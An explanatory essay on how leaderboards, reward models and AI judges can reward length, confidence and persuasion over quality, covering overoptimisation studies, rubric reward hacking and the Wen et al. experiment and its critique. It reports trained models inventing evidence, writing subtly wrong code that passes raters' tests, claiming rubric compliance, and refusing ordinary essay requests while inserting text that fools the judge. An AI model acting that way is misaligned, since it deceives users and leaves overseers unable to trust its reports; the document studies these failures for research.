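LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference is ordinary noise. It also points out that the gain in the simulation depends on $s$, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in. On Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes, while a 100-point lead means about 64%.

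Eleven points is close to what luck alone would produce. A score based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. But companies' variants may differ in training and style, and if they do, choosing the best one can bring a lasting gain in votes.

LMArena says that a benchmark ought to work this way because it helps providers find their best models. LMArena is right if the winning variant is more useful, but a variant can also win because it is longer and more cheerful. In September 2025, LMArena began to mark a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after its release. Those votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but if the model won because of its length and cheerfulness, new voters with the same tastes will confirm its score.

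The two sides also disagree about who benefited. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy for a few preferred companies and found no academic lab testing models privately. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any provider may test as many variants as the system can handle. Both accounts may be accurate, because a rule can be open to everyone and still mostly help companies that know about it and have many models to test. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and thought LMArena was showing one of them too rarely, while LMArena was defending its own product.

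One of the disputes is mostly about definitions. LMArena objects that open models account for 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8%. The lower figure, which Singh and colleagues' paper gives as 8.9%, covers only fully open-source models. The paper lists models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

Arena's data can also be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would react. Since AI judges can favour markdown more than people do, part of the gain could also come from a change in formatting.

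### When style helps the reader

A company would go too far if it tried to remove every effect of style from its ratings, because style can make a response more useful. Someone following instructions will find the next step sooner in a numbered list than in a dense paragraph. Tone can also be what the user asked for. Arena found that very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and suggests this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where a polite reply would not do what the user asked.

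Human preferences aren't enough to decide which features deserve credit. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that differences between human and AI judges can be harmful, neutral or even good, since people have biases too. If the aim is to match human preferences, it recommends correcting AI judges toward them. A company that wants useful answers needs to know how each feature affects readers.

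One way to test whether a surface feature helps or misleads readers is to add it to some correct answers and some false ones, then observe what readers do. Suppose 60% of readers correctly carry out the advice in a plain, correct answer, and 40% believe a plain, false one. If numbered steps raise the first figure to 75% and leave the second at 40%, they are helpful. If an assertive tone leaves the first at 60% and raises the second to 55%, it is misleading. Asking readers which version they prefer wouldn't reveal this difference, because they might like both changes equally.

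Headings make a correct answer easier to follow and a false one more convincing, and many other features probably do the same. If headings raise both the share of readers who follow a correct answer and the share who believe a false one by 15 percentage points, and the model is right nine times out of ten, then for every 1,000 readers, 135 more will follow good advice and 15 more will believe something false. That is a good trade for questions about removing a stain, but for questions about lead in a baby's formula, the harm from those 15 false beliefs could easily outweigh the benefit.

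A confident tone is useful if the model sounds sure when it is right and doubtful when it isn't. A company can test this by checking a sample of confident and hesitant answers for errors. In their experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the model which tone to use, so the tone didn't indicate how much the model knew, but raters still trusted the assertive answers more.

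## Training a reward model and noticing when its score stops tracking quality

Raters' preference for long, confident answers matters most once a reward model has learned it, because the reward model then applies it to every answer the language model writes during training.

### Turning choices into scores

Reward models typically rely on the Bradley-Terry method, which Arena also uses to rank models. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the method assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

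$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from Arena's formula. If the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. The difference between the scores is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's.

To build a reward model for OpenAI's summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues started with a language model that could already summarise and added an output that produces a single number. They then adjusted the model to reduce the average of

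$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

over all the raters' comparisons. This loss is 0.31 if the chosen summary scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training therefore pushes hardest on pairs where the scores contradict the rater's choice.

A reward model's scores can only be used to compare answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change any of the model's predictions about which answer raters prefer. So an answer about tax that scores 4 isn't necessarily better than an answer about lead that scores 2.

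Suppose that being correct adds 1.0 to the log-odds that raters prefer an answer, and each extra 100 words adds 0.5. When a correct and a wrong answer are equally long, the raters pick the correct one 73% of the time. If the wrong answer is 200 words longer, they split evenly. If it is 300 words longer, its log-odds are 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so they pick it about 62% of the time, and a reward model that learns these choices well will score it half a point higher than the correct answer. A language model trained on that score can gain a point only once by getting the facts right, but it can gain another half point every time it adds 100 words.

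### More labels make the bias more certain

If nine of these raters choose between the correct answer and the wrong one that is 300 words longer, the majority picks the wrong one about 78% of the time. With 101 raters, the majority picks it more than 99% of the time. With only a few votes, the correct answer sometimes wins by chance.

The same thing happens when a company estimates how strongly raters lean towards the wrong answer. After 100 comparisons like this one, the 95% confidence interval for the log-odds runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. After 10,000, it runs from about 0.46 to 0.54. The extra labels remove nearly all the random noise, but the estimate settles on 0.5 instead of the −1.0 it would reach without the raters' preference for longer answers.

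The usual test of a reward model measures how often its scores match raters' choices on comparisons held back from training, so it doesn't reveal that the model has learned the bonus for length. On these pairs, a reward model that has learned the bonus matches the raters 62% of the time, while one that always scores the correct answer higher matches them 38% of the time. A team that picks the reward model with the higher match rate will therefore pick the biased one.

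A reward model can also favour longer text more than its raters do. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, then checked how often others preferred the improved version. People preferred it 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. But when the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%, a gap that barely shows in the overall figures.

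The reward model had learned much more than length. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised its accuracy in predicting raters' choices by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

### Summaries that got worse as their scores rose

Training on these scores worked well at first. People preferred the larger model's summaries to ones written by the original posters, and still did about 65% of the time after the team adjusted for length.

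Stiennon and colleagues then tested how much they could optimize a model against the reward model's scores. They trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, allowing some to move much further from the starting model than others, and had people compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

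The reward model's score rose steadily even as quality fell. The raters could tell that the summaries had become worse, but the team found out only because it asked them.

ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, failed in the same way when the team selected summaries for high ROUGE scores, but quality peaked sooner and at a lower level. Even when nobody was optimising for it, ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary models but only about 50% on summaries from the model trained on human feedback. A measure that helps compare weak models can therefore be useless for comparing better ones.

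### The overoptimisation curve

Finding the peak precisely would take a fresh set of human comparisons for each amount of training. To avoid this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels as proxies, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the gold scores of the resulting answers.

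They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is roughly how far the new model's answers have moved from the original model's:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the new model writes answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model would write it, and the average is over the new model's answers. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and about 3 if every answer the new model writes is 20 times as likely as before. Gao and colleagues measured distance as the square root of the divergence, $d$.

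The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. This gives

$$d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}},$$

and the gold score, measured from the original model's average, followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how fast further optimisation erodes the gain. The team chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, which is a much harder test than fitting a curve after the results are known.

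With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. At $d = 3$, or about 22,000 answers, the gold score falls to 0.75, the same as for choosing the best of six. The proxy score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to $d$.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, following the curve $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ with its own coefficients. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further from the original for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for reinforcement learning could be far too high for best-of-$n$.

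Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The team tried only two language model sizes, though.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model, but they don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

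### When the gold standard shares the raters' bias

The gold standard in Gao and colleagues' experiments was itself a model trained on human ratings, so the curves measure how far a proxy departs from the model that supplied its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't capture the gap between the labels and what people want.

Suppose the gold score in the illustration includes a bonus for length that helps no reader and grows by 0.3 for each unit of $d$. Usefulness is then the gold score minus $0.3d$, or $d(0.7 - 0.25d)$.

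| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gold score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 18 | 1.4 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 | −0.15 |

Usefulness peaks at about 18 answers, but the gold score keeps rising until about 150. Between those points, the answers become less useful while both the proxy and gold scores rise. If human raters share the gold score's bias toward length, their ratings will rise too. At 22,000 answers, the results are less useful than the original model's, although the gold score is still well above zero.

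### Checking the score during training

To check whether the reward model still predicts what people prefer, a company can regularly show raters pairs of answers, one from the current model and one from an earlier version, to prompts it hasn't trained on. It then compares the raters' choices with the reward model's predictions. If the current model's answer scores one point higher in each pair, raters should choose it about 73% of the time. If they choose it in only 220 of 400 pairs, or 55%, the gap is far too large to be chance. The 55% alone would correctly indicate that the model was still improving, but comparing it with the predicted 73% gives an earlier warning that the scores are becoming too high.

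Such a gap doesn't prove that quality is falling. Some answers score high partly by luck, as does the best of many variants on Arena. If half the variation in proxy scores is random noise, under simple assumptions only half of each predicted gain is real, but more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues point out that this noise can't explain a falling gold score. They attribute the fall mainly to mistakes the reward model makes when scoring answers unlike any in its training data.

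These comparisons can't detect a bias that the raters share with the reward model. In the example, the reward model predicts that the longer, wrong answer will win 62% of the time, and the raters choose it 62% of the time, so the check would show no problem.

Counting surface features in the answers as training goes on takes much less work. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments on data from Anthropic's early assistant, about 8% of the answers that raters preferred were in list form, and so were about 8% of the ones they rejected. After training, roughly half the model's answers were lists. The raters' choices don't suggest that they wanted more lists, so the reward models' preference for them apparently came from something else. A jump like this is a good reason to read some of the answers, but the method only catches changes in features that someone has thought to count.

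### What the usual remedies leave in place

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually by averaging them, so that an answer can't win because of a quirk in just one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found this promising in experiments that, like Gao and colleagues', used labels from a gold reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human comparisons. For each task, they trained 25 reward models of each size. These differed only in the random choices made during training, and all 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when the models came from different initial training runs, any two of them gave their highest scores to different answers in a set of 16 more than half the time.

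When Eisenstein and colleagues used the average score from five such models to choose the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a typical single reward model. These figures may be too favourable because a larger reward model trained on the same data was used to judge the comparisons.

The ensemble didn't prevent the sharp increase in lists, because its members shared the same error. It also didn't stop summaries from doubling in length or copying more from the original post. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. Training for factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, since making fewer claims leaves less to get wrong.

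*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that disagreement among AI judges, like disagreement among human raters, gives no information about an error they all share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this happening on school maths problems, where the answers are known. Replacing one AI judge with several made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy fell. If all the judges learn from raters who prefer longer answers, their agreement will make the company more confident in that preference.

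A KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from where it started. Stiennon and colleagues trained on

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)},$$

where this $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.2$, making a padded answer 20 times as likely as before costs about 0.6 points, which outweighs the half point for 100 extra words. But a correct answer that the original model rarely gave would incur the same cost. The penalty depends on how much an answer's probability has changed and not on whether the answer is any good.

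In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result could depend on their settings.

Early stopping works only if the company can tell when quality peaks, and the proxy score doesn't show this because it has no peak of its own. Human comparisons can show when raters begin to like the answers less. In the table, a company guided by raters who prefer longer answers would stop at 150 answers per prompt, which is much better than 22,000 but well past 18, where the answers are most useful.

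New labels address the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar answers. Raters who prefer 500 words to 200 may hate 3,000, but a reward model trained only on shorter answers may keep giving higher scores for length. Once raters have compared some 3,000-word answers, the next reward model can learn when to stop rewarding length. By Gao and colleagues' estimate, splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds with fresh labels adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

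But people supply the new labels. If they still prefer a padded, wrong 500-word answer to a correct 200-word one, each new reward model will learn the same preference. Training may also have made the wrong answers more convincing by then.

### AI judges that give credit too easily

Many developers now use rubric points as the training reward, and an AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets. The model being trained can then exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the rubric's omissions.

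In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI separated these two problems. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. They then checked the results with a panel of three stronger AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. On answers from the untrained model, the same judge had wrongly given credit in only 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts. These measures have different denominators, but the increase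 during training shows that a judge's error rate on an untrained model's answers is a poor guide to how far a model can exploit that judge.

With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for things the answer implied but didn't state, and for mentioning the right topic without making the required point.

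The training score didn't indicate when to stop training. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training score was still rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They showed the language model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As training progressed, this likelihood rose, then stopped rising at about the same time as the panel's scores. The likelihood measures how fully the model has absorbed the rubric, so it probably can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

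### Rubric scores that rise while answers get worse

Even with the better judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that a higher rubric score could mean a worse answer. When the panel of three AI models compared medical answers using the rubric, it chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

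The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of content criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met fell slightly for criteria about avoiding problems. The invented rubric about lead had the same weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this pattern doesn't prove the cause of the decline. They also trained each configuration only once, and the panel consisted of AI models, which may miss some of the same problems.

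*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. After the team trains a small model on medical rubrics, the model's score rises from 26.6 to 32.1 on rubrics of that kind but falls from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that doctors wrote and the team kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model writes almost 11,000 characters and meets neither of the doctors' two criteria. An AI judge did all the scoring, so the figures don't show whether doctors would agree.

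The team also found a way to detect the problem before training. It edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as merely rewording an answer changed it. From these figures, a developer could predict that training would produce answers full of medical terms, with the important advice missing or buried.

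Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% didn't restore the score on the doctors' criteria, so length alone didn't explain the fall. A stronger KL penalty restored the score only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning. The score regained about a third of what it had lost when the same criteria were grouped and an answer got a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group.

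In a group of four equally weighted criteria, if an answer has a 50% chance of meeting each of three, meeting the fourth earns on average half as many points as it would if the points were simply added. If each chance is 90%, it earns almost three times as many as simple addition would give. This discourages the model from collecting easy points while neglecting the rest. The full method also cancels a group's points if the answer does something specifically wrong, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with it scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, better than with ordinary rubric training but far below the untrained model's 54.1.

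The decline didn't occur in every field. When two AI judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine, but in writing both almost always preferred the trained one. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model 1.2% of the time and the other 90.3%. A developer using only one of these judges could have concluded either that training improved the science model or that it made the model worse.

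A rising total score can also hide losses in particular qualities. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some parts of the rubric score consistently fell while the total rose, because training favoured qualities that many criteria covered. Reporting each part separately would reveal these losses, but only in qualities the rubric covers.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes how models can even raise their scores by claiming that their answers are correct or follow the rubric. When an AI judge regraded such answers with instructions to ignore these claims, their scores fell. Late in one training run, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts. The rubric can't distinguish good answers from bad ones on those prompts, and a developer who sees nearly perfect scores may think the problem is solved.

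*Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends grading answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge's score rises faster than the stronger judge's, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. To counter this, the paper proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each step so that the rubric keeps changing. This doesn't help with criteria that were never in the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training, which could help with missing criteria if the repair process finds them.

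### Deceiving the stronger judge

Checking a weak judge against a stronger one fails if the model being trained learns to mislead both. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. Some of the smaller judges scored an answer immediately, while others reasoned about it first.

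Language models trained with judges that immediately gave a score followed the familiar pattern. Most eventually got the highest possible score from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the fall, though larger judges delayed it.

For models trained with judges that reasoned first, the gold judge's scores kept rising too, so anyone relying on those scores would have concluded that the training had worked. But when the researchers read one of these models' answers, they found it refusing ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and adding text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. They found the same strategy in more than 100 answers they checked. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times but could not prevent it.

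The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, this small model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. Two other models given similar training didn't score as high on that test.

The judges' accuracy before training did little to predict how the trained models would score. A judge that scored immediately with the help of rubrics agreed with the gold judge at an alpha of 0.897, and one that reasoned first agreed at 0.893. But the gold judge's scores fell for models trained with the first judge and rose for models trained with the second. At least one model trained with the second judge had learned to deceive the gold judge.

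The researchers discovered the deception by reading the answers. Almost anyone could have done the same, because a refusal to write a simple essay is obvious. Reading is much less likely to expose a confident falsehood like the one about lead.

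## Testing whether a trained model became better or only more convincing

To find out whether training made a model better or only more convincing, a company needs questions whose answers it knows and its raters don't. It keeps a copy of the model from before training and has both versions answer the same questions. Raters then judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. For each version, the company compares the number of answers the raters approve with the number that are correct.

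Approval alone isn't enough. Suppose that before training, a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. After training, they approve 70 answers instead of 60. That could happen in either of these ways:

| | Correct answers | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
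| After training, if the model improved | 75 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| After training, if it only became more convincing | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The raters' false positive rate (the share of wrong answers they approve) is still 40% if the model improved, but has risen to 60% if it only became more convincing.

The false positive rate can also be misleading, because training changes which answers are wrong. Suppose 25 of the 50 wrong answers contain obvious errors and 25 contain subtle ones, and raters approve 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. Training then corrects 20 of the answers with obvious errors and changes nothing else. Raters now approve 16 of the remaining 30 wrong answers, so the false positive rate has risen from 40% to 53% although no answer has become more convincing. The company can avoid this by comparing the two versions only on questions that both got wrong. On those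 30 questions, raters approve 16 wrong answers from each version.

### The experiment on people

Wen and colleagues ran this test on QuALITY, the questions about long passages, and APPS, the programming problems. They reduced each QuALITY question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. When both versions of the model get such a question wrong, they defend the same option, so only their arguments differ. Two wrong programs can differ in more ways, and raters may approve one more often because it is closer to being right.

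The team trained two small models, Llama 2 7B for QuALITY and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for code, using three different rewards. One reward model for QuALITY was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For code, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests.

For QuALITY, the team hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork. After a ten-item trial, it kept 35 and dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For code, it kept 10 of 20 students after removing those who were careless or seemed to be using ChatGPT. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than an unscreened group.

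Raters had three minutes to judge a QuALITY answer, with access to the passage, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. On QuALITY, a correct verdict paid $3 and any other paid $1.50. On code, a fully confident verdict paid $9 if right and $1 if wrong, a fairly confident one paid $4 or $2, and "unsure" paid $2. Raters on the code task could therefore maximize their expected pay by always claiming full confidence. The team wanted to discourage "unsure" and warns against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. It counted an answer as approved if the rater's confidence in it was above 50%.

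| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

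Correctness barely changed. For the run with Arena votes, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports a 1.8-point fall. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the rise can't be explained by the trained model making fewer of the easier mistakes. Before training, the raters were already approving about four in ten wrong QuALITY answers. Afterwards, their error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

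These figures are enough to work out which answers gained the extra approval. Approvals include right and wrong answers, while errors consist of wrong answers approved and right answers rejected. It follows that

$$\text{change in wrong answers approved} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta\text{approval} + \Delta\text{error} - \Delta\text{correctness}\right).$$

For code, if correctness stayed the same, about 14.4 points of the extra approval went to wrong programs, which is practically all of it. A two-point gain in correctness would lower that to 13.4. With Arena votes, wrong answers account for 9.3 of the 9.4 points of extra approval. With the other QuALITY reward, raters approved about 11 more wrong answers in every hundred and about five fewer correct ones.

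The false positive rates are based on about 100 wrong answers from each version, because the team chose 200 of its 250 questions so that both versions were right on about half and both were wrong on the rest. If each answer got one verdict, the margin of error on each rise is about 13 percentage points either way. The rises are therefore probably real, but their size is uncertain.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two QuALITY comparisons and for nine of the ten programmers, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible people. Raters also put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes for both versions, and on code they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

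A check on consistency would not have caught the problem, since the programmers' verdicts matched one another better than they matched the truth.

### How the wrong answers changed

The untrained QuALITY model also made up evidence, but raters often noticed that the evidence was irrelevant, or that an argument switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. When asked about open-access journals, it supported the wrong option with invented figures for the economic benefits, and a rater cited those figures as a reason to agree.

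Raters could look for the evidence in the passage, but its 5,000 tokens take about 15 minutes to read, so in three minutes they could only search for parts of it. Some of the trained model's evidence was also real text taken out of context, so a rater who searched for the quotation would have found it.

On code, the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five. One rater was fully confident in a program that had passed four of the rater's tests, although it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The trained model's wrong programs also had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, and the model had been trained to pass tests of that kind.

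As a control, Wen and colleagues trained versions with correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the larger increase there. But approval rose only slightly or fell, so the raters mostly missed the improvement. On QuALITY, where the reward depended only on the chosen option, the explanations stayed weak and raters often marked "unsure". A company that relied on approval could have preferred the more convincing model to the more accurate one.

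The team also tried a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. An earlier version had almost perfectly recognised faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The detector did little better than chance on wrong programs from this experiment.

### The stories that the code cut short

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect came from faults in the training. They reran the experiment's QuALITY training with Arena votes and, as in the original, the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models had learned to give the same letter in about 98% of their answers, A for some models and B for others. The starting model from the original project already answered B 88.5% of the time.

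They found a likely cause in the code, which kept only about the first 480 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough to settle the question. GPT-4o will have misjudged some cases, but a model given a tenth of a story will clearly have to guess often.

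The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but none of the story. It could learn which arguments people tend to accept, but it couldn't check them against the story. In most cases, then, the language model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, but training could still reward a more convincing argument for a guess.

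Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. Readers could hardly have learned from the table what was missing.

In their corrected run, the critics gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. This required switching to Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 can't take in more than 4,096 tokens. They also told the model to reason before choosing an option and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to about 72%, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

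To find out how much the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story made a large difference to what the model could learn. But in this run reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, even though the text was missing again. Their summary attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text, but this result contradicts that explanation. The change of model or prompts must have played some part, and they didn't test those separately.

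Under the critics' definition, a model is reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the reward, only if its accuracy falls as the reward rises. That also leaves out a model that stays near 50% accuracy but learns to argue better, which is close to what happened in the original study with people. Only new raters could show whether the arguments in the run with shortened stories had become more convincing, and the critics didn't repeat the human part of the study.

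The repaired run has the same gap. Suppose the raters' false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2% in that run, as it did in the original experiment. The share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% with training, so the raters would have approved about 24 wrong answers per hundred answers before training and about 20 afterwards. Training can therefore leave users who trust the raters better off, even though it makes each remaining mistake harder to catch.

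The critics reran only one of the three setups because they had an academic budget and each run with full stories occupied eight high-end processors for about three days. The other QuALITY reward model also lacked the story, so the same objection applies to it. On code, they found that the training software cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would help explain why raters found them hard to follow. Still, the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these two restrictions explained most of the effect on code.

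### The original team's reply

The original team replied that the flaws in the rewards were deliberate, because it wanted to see what happens when a model learns from flawed supervision. It had neither told the model to deceive people nor rewarded deception directly. It withheld the story from the reward model because real raters often can't check a long document in the time they have. It also said that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that although the largest companies might be able to afford long inputs, many others might not.

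Human raters can also lack what they need to judge an answer, as the rater did in the invented case about lead. But the people whose verdicts trained the first reward model had aids that the reward model lacked, including a tool that checked whether a quotation appeared in the story. A rater who can check some quotations gives a model at least some incentive to quote accurately.

Shortening inputs is harder to defend as typical of ordinary training. A company that wanted a model to answer questions about stories would notice fairly soon that the model wasn't getting most of the story, if only because its accuracy didn't improve. The original paper also describes its training as standard and innocuous, while the reply calls the work a "model organism", meaning a model deliberately built to study a problem. The model may well have learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, but its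 training on QuALITY probably wasn't typical.

### Whether raters can be misled

The flaws in the training barely weaken the evidence that raters can be misled. Raters had the whole passage and earned more for being right, yet they approved wrong answers much more often after the model was trained than before. This holds regardless of how the model learned to write its arguments. Raters had three minutes per answer, which limits how far the result applies to more careful work.

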